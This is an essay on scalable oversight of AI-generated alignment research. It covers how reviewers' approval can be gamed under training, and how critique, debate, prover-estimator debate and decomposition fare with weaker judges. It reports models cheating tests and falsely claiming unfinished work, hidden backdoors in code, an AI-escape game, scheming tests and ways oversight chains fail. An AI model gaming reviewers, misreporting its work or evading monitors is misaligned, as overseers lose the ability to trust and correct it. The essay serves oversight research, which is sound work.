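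A reviewer can protect herself to some extent by rejecting whatever an AI can't support with evidence. Suppose an AI writes code that works only if a certain large number is prime, and it reliably intuits that the number is prime but can't show it. Leike would reject the code, even though it may well work. This policy rejects more good ideas as AI systems come to know more that they can't explain. Leike discusses an example in which an AI accurately predicts a new drug's effects but can't explain them, and human trials are too short to reveal side effects that develop slowly.

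### How much easier judging would have to be

The strong form of the claim, that people without help never accept a bad proposal although they may miss good ones, is almost certainly false for research proposals. Reviewers in the first Stanford study gave an above-average score to a proposal that copied an existing method step by step, and many AI ideas that reviewers liked on paper did badly in practice. If the strong form were true, a developer could train a generator on people's approval and trust whatever it learned to produce.

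The weak form is that people with AI help can judge proposals better than they could produce them with the same help. Leike's plan depends only on this form, because he expects reviewers to have assistants about as capable as the generator. But the weak form can be true without being very useful. Suppose one in a hundred of a team's own ideas is good, compared with one in ten of the AI ideas it approves. Judging is easier for this team than producing, yet nine-tenths of the AI ideas it approves are bad.

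The advantage also depends on what a reviewer has to distinguish. An expert can often dismiss a poor paper within an hour or two, which may give her too much confidence in her judgement. Telling a good paper from an excellent one is harder, because it can depend on whether the findings will still be useful years later. In psychology, researchers spent years building on well-known results before others repeated the original experiments and could not reproduce many of them.

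Critics of the plan also object that people accept informal arguments too easily. Formal proofs don't fully solve this, since someone still has to argue informally that the definitions in a proof match what people care about. In cryptography, experts can reject many new ciphers quickly, but only because researchers have spent decades discovering the attacks a cipher must withstand. That work probably took far more effort than designing AES, a cipher used all over the internet, and nobody has yet proved AES secure.

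Defenders reply that even here it is easier to recognise a successful attack, or a good argument that a definition is inadequate, than to think of one. This seems right, but a fair comparison should include the work of learning how to judge. Earlier generations have already done most of that work in an old field, while reviewers in a young field have to discover what can go wrong as they judge the proposals.

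Judging ideas is much easier than producing them in mathematics, physics and computer science, perhaps because these fields define precisely what they study. Alignment researchers have no comparable definition of, say, honesty in an AI model, so a reviewer must judge both the experiment and whether it measures the right thing. But a good definition may also be easier to recognise than to invent. Mathematicians took well over a century after Newton to define a limit precisely, yet students today can learn in a few weeks why the definition works. The gap between judging and producing ideas in alignment is probably smaller than in mathematics and larger than in philosophy, and it varies widely within the field. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about the parts that experiments and formal methods can check.

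### When the generator learns what reviewers like

Training can remove much of the reviewer's advantage. If a developer rewards a generator for proposals that reviewers approve, the generator can get more reward by writing better proposals or by making bad ones look better. Reviewers' approval then stops tracking quality because the generator is optimising for approval, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

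The generator can exploit errors that reviewers make consistently, such as leniency towards proposals from distant fields. If their errors were random, no feature of a proposal would reliably earn undeserved marks. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks "hard to supervise" when people make consistent errors in judging them. Their examples include predicting from a laboratory honesty test how a model will behave elsewhere, and combining the evidence from many studies that share assumptions.

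Some critics use a counting argument to show that a reviewer's approval alone can't guarantee quality. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would impress a reviewer and that only 2¹⁰⁰ of them describe a plan that works. A system that picked an impressive document at random would almost never pick a working plan, and choosing a still more impressive one wouldn't help. One reply is that the same count applies to human authors, who don't seem to be wrong nearly that often. People reason towards a conclusion rather than picking documents at random, and readers who can question them about their reasoning are harder to fool than readers who see only the result. But an AI system may reason so differently from people that it could more easily invent an explanation for them than give its real one. The counting argument doesn't establish how often a real system would go wrong.

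Longer reviews should help. In a quick review, making work look good is probably easier than making it good. If well-informed critics spend weeks looking for holes, doing the work properly may become the easier way to pass. But training needs many verdicts, so most will have to be quick. A developer could also train a system to imitate existing research without rewarding approval. The system would then have no more reason to mislead reviewers than the researchers it copies do, though it might not become much better than they are.

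In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) proposes grading how an AI system investigates a question. He is responding to a worry he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of automated alignment research, that people who don't know how to do the research will pass their own mistakes on to the system. Those people may still be able to grade research more easily than they can do it, but the difference may be small. In a 2021 debate about how suddenly AI would become powerful, for instance, onlookers found it hard to tell which side was right.

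In Clymer's scheme, graders check whether the system revises its conclusions when the evidence changes and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. The developer hopes that this behaviour carries over to questions that nobody can grade. As a partial check, the developer could leave recent research out of the training data and see whether the system rediscovers the main results.

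Clymer acknowledges that this works only if the system is already making an honest effort. A system that wanted approval would learn to look like a careful investigator, and graders would have no reason to mark it down. Under this scheme, people don't have to judge each conclusion, but they do have to judge the system's motives, which may be no easier. One reader of Clymer's post adds that by "slop" the critics mean subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work. When that reader uses language models for mathematics or unusual algorithms, finding and fixing the mistakes seems to take longer than doing the work from scratch.

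### What a weak judge can gain from many ideas

If nobody is exploiting her mistakes, even a poor judge can gain a lot by choosing from a large number of ideas. Suppose that quality and the reviewer's score are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the two rise together in a straight-line relationship, with correlation r. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, an idea with a score of s has an expected quality of rs. The top-scored of n ideas therefore has an expected quality of

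r × E(n),

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. E(n) is 1.54 for ten ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The same correlation determines the reviewer's pairwise accuracy. For any two ideas, the difference in quality and the difference in score are also jointly normal with correlation r. The reviewer picks the better idea when both differences have the same sign, which happens with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A reviewer who picks the better idea 60% of the time has an r of about 0.31. Her favourite among 100 ideas will on average be 0.77 standard deviations above the mean quality, and an idea at that level would be better than about 78% of ideas.

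The table gives the expected quality of the top-scored idea, in standard deviations above the average.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.47 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.24 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

A reviewer who reads ten ideas carefully and judges them with 70% accuracy does better than one who skims a hundred with 60% accuracy. Since AI systems can produce almost any number of ideas, a laboratory will often gain more from improving its judgement than from asking for more ideas.

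We don't know which row of the table describes real reviewers. In the second Stanford study, the correlation between the expected and actual effectiveness of AI ideas was 0.17. If that were the true figure, the best-scored of 100 ideas would beat the average by 0.43 standard deviations. But the 95% interval for the correlation ran from about −0.25 to 0.54, which corresponds to a range from a loss of 0.63 standard deviations to a gain of 1.35. The measured correlation also includes noise from how the ideas were executed, so the true gain in quality could be larger.

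Under these assumptions, choosing from more ideas always helps, although each further gain requires many more ideas than the last. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes the same argument, that selecting more strictly on an imperfect score keeps improving the result, and then calls it "a little too rosy". The formula accounts only for scores that mislead through luck. Some ideas score highly by chance, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests.

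Suppose instead that one proposal in a thousand contains a mistake so persuasive that the reviewer gives it the highest score regardless of its quality. These proposals are average in quality, and she judges all the others with 60% accuracy. Her expected gain is 0.47 standard deviations with ten ideas and 0.70 with a hundred. With a thousand ideas it falls to 0.37, because there is a 63% chance that at least one contains such a mistake. With ten thousand, she will almost certainly choose a proposal with such a mistake, and her expected gain is close to zero. Beyond a certain pool size, adding more ideas therefore makes her choice worse on average, even if the generator isn't trying to fool her.

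### When approval rises and quality does not

Many laboratories will approve or reject each proposal instead of picking a single winner. Suppose 5% of an AI system's ideas are good, and a reviewer passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, she passes 40 of the 50 good ones and 95 of the 950 bad ones. About 30% of the ideas she accepts are good, six times the original share, so her review is useful.

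Now suppose that the developer trains the generator on her verdicts and it learns to get 40% of its bad ideas past her. She still approves 40 good ideas, but she now also approves 380 bad ones, so fewer than 10% of the accepted ideas are good. The generator produces no more good ideas than before, but her approval rate has risen from 13.5% to 42%. A developer who tracked only that rate would conclude that the generator had become three times as good.

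In practice, training would probably also raise the share of the generator's ideas that are good. That share would have to rise from 5% to about 17% for 30% of accepted ideas to still be good. Whether training on approval helps therefore depends on whether the generator improves faster at research or at impressing the reviewer. The reviewer can't tell which from her own verdicts, because both kinds of improvement make her approve more proposals.

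### Which mistakes cost more

When an AI system can easily write new proposals, accepting a bad idea is usually worse than missing a good one. A laboratory can make up for missed ideas by generating more, but every idea it accepts takes people's time and computing power.

Suppose that reading a proposal takes 15 minutes and carrying it out takes 100 hours, close to the average in the second Stanford study. The original reviewer, who passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, needs 1,000 proposals to find 40 good ideas. Reading them takes 250 hours, and carrying out the 135 she accepts takes 13,500. A stricter reviewer, who passes only 40% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones, needs 2,000 proposals to find 40 good ideas. Reading them takes 500 hours, but carrying out the 59 she accepts takes only 5,900. The stricter reviewer misses more good ideas, but her total is less than half the original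 reviewer's because she accepts far fewer bad ones.

A laboratory can accept more bad ideas when testing them takes little time or money. An idea is worth testing if its chance of being good, multiplied by the benefit of a good idea, exceeds its chance of being bad, multiplied by the loss from a bad one. When 30% of accepted ideas are good, the benefit of a good one has to be about 2.4 times the loss from a bad one, and when fewer than 10% are good, it has to be 9.5 times that loss. If an AI agent can test an idea in an hour and a success would save months of work, the laboratory should try almost everything. It can also tolerate more wrong acceptances when it is exploring many directions at once and no important decision depends on any one of them.

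Strict review also becomes harmful when reviewers always miss the same kind of idea. The calculation above assumes that a good idea the reviewer rejects has a fair chance of passing later in another version. But a reviewer who doesn't see the point of a particular test may reject every proposal that includes it, and doubling the number of proposals won't change her mind. In safety research, a missed idea could also be the only experiment that would have revealed a danger, and missing it might do far more harm than wasting a few hundred hours.

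### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute expect reviewers' advantage to shrink as AI systems do more of the research. They argue that a system's errors will be harder to find than human ones even if it doesn't deliberately sabotage its work. They give five reasons, some with more evidence than others.

Developers train AI systems on people's approval, and this optimisation pressure will tend to leave the errors that people overlook. Human researchers also want approval from referees and funders, so the difference is one of degree. The argument follows from how training works, provided that training rewards approval of the research itself, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. The AI ideas in the Stanford studies looked better on paper than they turned out to be, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict, but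 nobody had trained that generator on reviewers' scores of research proposals.

AI systems may also make "alien" mistakes, which people would be unlikely to make and reviewers therefore don't look for. The revealing file name described earlier is an obvious example that anyone who thought to look could fix. A subtler mistake could arise because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues. If an AI system writes a test of another model's honesty, the style alone might reveal to that model that it is being tested, which a human reviewer would find hard to notice. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often such mistakes occur or how often reviewers miss them.

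They also expect errors in AI research to be more correlated, because many copies of one system share the same training. This matters most when people combine studies. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten studies then test for scheming. Each would always clear an honest model and would clear a scheming one half the time. If all ten clear the model and their errors are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and none of them can detect scheming if it is false. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, even though no single study contains a mistake that a reviewer could point to.

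Human researchers share assumptions too, and whole fields have been wrong. Bowkis and colleagues offer no measurement showing that AI research is more correlated than human research, though Chen and colleagues' finding that AI models propose much more uniform ideas than people do gives the claim some support. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing methods for splitting a judgement into parts can recombine them correctly when the errors in those parts are correlated.

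The volume of AI research also makes review harder. A larger body of work contains more errors and more hidden connections between studies, and reviewers under pressure to read it all will check each piece less carefully. An AI agent could pick out the few most important papers, but people would then have to trust its judgement of what is important. This argument is better supported than most of the others Bowkis and colleagues give, since there are already more AI proposals than people can read. But greater volume also allows more replication, so it could help expose errors if laboratories used some of the extra capacity for checking.

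Finally, some AI research may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate at all. It might use concepts that no human researcher has, or rules of thumb learned from more data than a person could read. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, because it concerns systems far more capable than people, and Bowkis and colleagues have no example of such an argument in alignment research. It would also be the most serious if it happened, because more time would not help reviewers.

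The reasons can reinforce each other. People now usually define the measures of success, and AI agents try to improve their scores on them. If agents begin to define the measures too, a flaw that reviewers miss in one measure will carry over into every later study that uses it.

Bowkis and colleagues show that current AI systems make serious errors and misreport their own work. Their examples include convincing but false mathematical proofs and reports that oversell unfinished work. They also cite developers' figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many are still fairly easy to catch. They only predict that reviewers will catch fewer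 errors as the tasks become harder to check, and fewer than they would in human work.

Researchers could test part of this prediction now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. To compare AI errors with human ones, the organisers would need a second collection containing human errors that do similar damage. They would also need to include errors that AI systems make unintentionally, because these may leave different traces from errors hidden on purpose.

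## Critique, debate and decomposition with a weaker judge

A reviewer who would miss a flaw on her own may still recognise it once someone points it out. Several scalable oversight schemes depend on this. AI systems look for weak points in a piece of work, and a less capable person or model, usually called the judge, decides whether the work is good.

Suppose an AI system proposes testing a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity while the model answers questions. Researchers would collect 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 lies, matched for topic and length, then train the detector on half of them and test it on the rest. The proposal mentions only in an appendix that researchers will produce the lies by instructing the model to answer falsely. None of the honest answers follow such an instruction, so the detector could classify every answer correctly by recognising the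 instruction, and a perfect score would not show that it can detect lying. The study also needs cases in which the model receives the instruction but tells the truth.

A reviewer with fifteen minutes reads the main text, sees two matched groups and approves the study.

### Critique

A critique is a written account of a proposal's flaws that the judge reads alongside the proposal. Here a good critique would cite the appendix to show that the instruction appears before every lie but never before an honest answer. The judge could confirm this in a minute. If a developer trained the critic by rewarding it whenever the judge accepted an objection, a convincing false objection would get the same reward as a true one.

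In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities that a critic's usefulness depends on: generating good work, discriminating between good and bad work, and critiquing, which means putting a flaw into words. A model can be better at one than at another. It might write the lie-detector proposal, give it a low score, and still be unable to say what is wrong with it. The judge would then have to take the low score on trust.

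According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and others found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so better critics may not be enough to keep up with better generators.

Critics also report problems that don't exist. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals have a serious flaw, and a critic finds the flaw in 16 of them but raises a plausible but mistaken objection to 24 of the 80 sound ones. Of its 40 objections, 24 (60%) are wrong. A judge who accepts them all rejects more sound proposals than flawed ones. Critique therefore helps her only if she can check what the critic says.

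### Debate and the single disputed step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the critic an opponent. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In a debate about the lie detector, one system defends the proposal and the other attacks it. The attacker says the groups aren't comparable, and the defender replies that they match in topic and length. The attacker then points to the instruction. If the defender claims that the honest answers follow the same instruction, the two disagree about a fact, which the judge can look up to settle the debate without knowing how to build a lie detector.

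The same method can work for long arguments. If an argument has 1,024 steps and the attacker knows where the mistake is, the attacker can say which half contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, one step remains, and the judge checks only that step.

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity to describe how much debate could help a judge with limited time. Working alone, the judge can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Many questions about who wins a board game belong to this class, because a winning plan must work against every reply. With three possible replies at each of ten turns, there are 59,049 lines of play. In a debate,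 the judge follows only one, in which both sides choose their best moves.

As a first demonstration, Irving and colleagues had AI systems debate which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The theoretical argument for debate makes strong assumptions. The honest debater must be able to find the faulty step, and the judge must be right about that step when the debate reaches it. The debaters must also really oppose each other, but capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Some positions may be easier to defend than others, whether or not they are true.

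For research proposals, the judge's final step is often the hardest to guarantee. The defender of the lie detector could admit that only the lies follow an instruction, but argue that the detector probably won't rely on that difference. This would narrow the debate to a prediction that no appendix can settle, and the judge would again have to forecast an experiment's result.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

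Debate can also fail when both sides know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. If the honest debater challenges a range at random, the challenge will usually fail.

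This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in debate experiments before the theory addressed it. A research proposal could have a similar problem. For example, both debaters might see that a predicted accuracy of 99% is impossible when 10% of the labels are wrong, but be unable to say which of 200 processing steps leaks information about the answers.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the honest side has the higher expected reward even with limited computing time. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that debaters must write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a software project, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

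Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own solution gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the last level, a person judges a small claim directly. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the right direction. Earlier levels have no human judgment to compare with, so the protocol checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous ones.

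Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims at the next level, the estimator is off by about one point. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding it, and the estimator can give the main claim a low probability without finding the flaw.

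Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average gains small. An honest prover can win if it can answer its own subclaims and its argument is "stable", meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Formally, if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. They corrected this definition after finding an error in an earlier version of the proof.

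Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority would require serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4, regardless of the number of studies. A claim that needs all q subclaims to be true is more fragile. Errors could fall on a different subclaim each time, so ρ equals q. For example, if ten subclaims are each wrong 2% of the time, the conclusion could be wrong 20% of the time.

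A proposal is usually sound only if many things are all right, and one leaking comparison group can ruin the study. Prover-estimator debate might therefore reject many sound proposals, or need a lot of training to recognise them. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, an attacker who challenges subclaims at random finds a single flaw in about one debate in 1,000. With a ρ of 4, a useful training signal should appear after on the order of 64 debates, but with a ρ of 10 the advantage over random challenges disappears. A proposer could make the lie-detector study less fragile by adding a second comparison group built differently.

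The number of subclaims at each level also has to stay small, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a judge could still get a particular proposal wrong. They also depend on the human verdict at the last level being correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proved theorems about the protocol but have not yet tested it with language models.

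### Decomposition

Decomposition splits a judgement into smaller ones that the reviewer can make, then combines them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Like debate, decomposition leads to small claims that someone can check, but it needs an answer to every part, whereas debate follows one disputed claim.

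Iterated amplification uses decomposition to train a better assistant. A person answers a hard question by giving subquestions to several copies of an AI assistant and combining their answers. The developer trains a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person then uses copies of the new assistant to answer harder questions.

A reward model learns to predict what people prefer and supplies the reward for training another system. In recursive reward modelling, systems trained this way help people evaluate more difficult work, and those evaluations train the next reward model. For the lie-detector proposal, one assistant might examine the data, another the statistics and a third the earlier literature. The reviewer would use their reports to grade the proposal, and her grades would train the reward model for the next generator.

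The reviewer could easily miss the leak in the comparison group. One assistant confirms that the two groups match in topic and length, and another confirms that the instruction reliably produces lies. Both are right, but neither has to check whether the instruction appears in only one group. If the reviewer doesn't check either, the next reward model learns to approve proposals with the same flaw.

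In experiments from 2020 that Zhang and colleagues describe, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Splitting the work is worthwhile only if each part is much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a reviewer judges a whole proposal correctly 70% of the time. If it is split into five parts and she must judge all of them correctly, she needs to be right about 93% of the time on each part to do equally well, assuming independent errors. If her total time stays the same, she also has only a fifth of it for each part.

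### Experiments on questions with known answers

To score a judge, researchers need to know the right answer, so they mostly test these schemes on questions that have one, such as programming problems and reading comprehension. None of the experiments by Elasky, Engels, Recchia and their colleagues used research proposals.

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before a weaker judge. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate made judges more accurate when only the debaters could read the passage a question was about. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did worse with stronger consultants, because the judges agreed with those consultants more often. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks and found smaller gains from debate,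 particularly when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Debate may therefore have helped partly by showing judges evidence they could not otherwise see. Many consultants in these studies also had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would have if they had been free to choose their answer.

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages by showing the judge the whole problem and letting a stronger model choose its own answer and argue for it. In the debate condition, the same model also acted as an independent critic of the answer. The judge then ruled each answer correct or incorrect. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles.

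They scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for correct answers combines the share of "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers that the judge recognised. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who approves everything. If 70% of answers are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

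The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy. For a sample that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself instead of summarising the arguments.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
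| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected about as many correct answers as before. When a laboratory chooses ideas, too, wrongly accepting one is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one.

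In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic had no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Because these problems occurred together, the experiment can't show which one mattered more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

Every model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers. This supports the view that judging an answer is easier than producing one, at least for problems with definite solutions. But models were also better at checking in the pairings where debate didn't help, so this advantage isn't enough to make a critic useful.

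Further tests suggest that almost all of the effect on judges came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues left out the later speeches, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. In the programming tests, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help. A reviewer who wants help with one proposal may therefore need only one independent critique, although longer debates could still be useful for training.

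The gain was smaller when the judge did better alone. With simpler instructions, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing did better without a critic, so debate added 7.3 points instead of 14.0. Replacing the judge with a model as strong as the critic raised the score on unexplained answers from 66.1% to 80.1%. With the critic's opening statement, the two judges scored 84.6% and 84.7%, so the weak judge with a critic did better than the strong judge alone.

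That is encouraging, but wherever debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and had labels of about the same quality. The judge's independent checking would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead the judge, but the critics in this study were free to argue for what they believed.

### What happens as the capability gap grows

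Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as an AI system becomes more capable than its overseer. They used four games: a debate before a judge, a search for hidden malicious functions in code, the party game Mafia, and a simulation in which an AI tries to escape from a company. They measured both skill in each game and general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time.

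In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question with a known answer. More capable judges did better on three of the four question sets, while more capable debaters were not noticeably better at misleading them. In the code game, stronger models inserted more working backdoors, but the overseer found these no harder to spot than weaker models' backdoors. The backdoors were often obvious to people, so the result doesn't show that stronger models would be bad at hiding subtle flaws.

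Engels and colleagues then used the trends to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so a chain of three independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time would succeed about 51% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps with the highest estimated success rate.

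With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for the escape game. The rates fell further with larger gaps. The debate estimate is less than two points better than guessing, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. An overseer who acts at random in the other games almost never wins, so their rates are not directly comparable with debate's. The estimates also extend straight lines fitted to single-step games and assume that steps fail independently, which might not be true of real steps.

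### Judges who expect the AI to be right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how human judges behave when they know that the AI is usually right, which experiments with weak AI judges don't show. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who thinks the generator is an excellent researcher may look for reasons to dismiss a critique of its work.

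In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers. They could talk to a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. Participants gave the probability of each answer before and after the conversation.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a two-point loss on the questions it got right would cancel out a six-point gain on the others. That trade could still be worthwhile if missing a flaw is much worse than doubting a sound proposal.

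In the second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. A reviewer who has spent an hour checking an AI's proposal may therefore feel surer of it without being better at finding its flaws.

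Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching experiments by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to answer correctly. People working with the model may have done better partly because they answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

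Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-choice questions, and a person knows the answer to 30% of them and guesses the rest. She is right 65% of the time on her own. If her knowledge is unrelated to the model's mistakes, answering what she knows and deferring to the model on everything else makes her right 82.5% of the time. She beats the model by 7.5 points without evaluating any of its arguments. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy gives 96.5%, an advantage of only 1.5 points. A good result with a weak model may therefore be little evidence that people can supervise a strong one, and a fair test should compare any scheme with simply trusting the AI.

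Recchia and colleagues suggest that the ideal judge has no prior opinion and doesn't know which side the AI favours. A reviewer of a single AI proposal always knows that the generator favours it. But when she chooses between two proposals from the same generator, a laboratory can hide which one the generator ranked higher and show her the arguments for and against both.

### Why partial verdicts are hard to recombine

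Even an unbiased judge may be unable to combine her verdicts on the parts of a proposal into a verdict on the whole. The protocols usually assume that one person can judge each small question correctly, an assumption Bowkis and colleagues dispute because many subtasks in research remain matters of judgement. Reviewers of the lie detector can check whether an instruction appears in both groups. But once the proposer has fixed that flaw, they still have to decide whether the lies a model tells when instructed are like those it tells without being told to. Experts could disagree about this however small the question becomes. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

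Their other objection is that the verdicts can be hard to combine, because for many research questions each verdict is a probability and the claims being judged may be correlated. Suppose the lie-detector study is sound only if five conditions hold, and reviewers correctly give each one a 90% chance. If the conditions are independent, the study has a 59% chance of being sound. If all five depend on the same assumption and hold or fail together, the chance is 90%. If no two can fail at once, it is 50%. A laboratory that funds studies with at least a 75% chance of being sound can't decide from the five verdicts alone.

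Asking how each pair of conditions is related would not always be enough to work out how likely they all are to hold. Suppose three conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, and learning whether one holds doesn't change the chance of either of the others. If the three are fully independent, the chance that all of them hold is 12.5%. But with the same pairwise relationships, it could also be 25% or zero, depending on how the three behave as a group. Bowkis and colleagues warn that collections of research papers can have hidden dependencies of this kind.

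Prover-estimator debate deals with part of the problem, because the estimator gives probabilities for every combination of subclaims at a given level. It can indicate, for instance, that exactly one of ten subclaims is false, which it could not do with separate probabilities. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional subclaim, and the protocol only ensures that the prover can't detect errors in the estimates. A false assumption shared by both debaters and the judge could still go unnoticed.

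The objection is strongest for conclusions that draw on a large body of research, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release. For a single proposal, one person can read all the verdicts together and look for shared assumptions, because there are few parts to judge. For larger collections, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI agent replace many papers with a few new studies that capture what can be learned from the originals. A different agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how much of the original information the new studies preserve. They also suggest having AI agents forecast sets of related events, then using the outcomes to check whether the agents combined the probabilities correctly.

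### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Weak-to-strong generalisation, by contrast, leaves the weak supervisor unaided. A developer trains a strong model on her labels, including the mistakes, and hopes the model will outperform her. This can happen if the model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly show it what the task is. For example, training on a reviewer's preferences between proposals might teach a model to look for sound experiments, and the model might then detect leaking comparison groups that she had missed.

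Researchers measure success with performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues used in their 2023 study of the method:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

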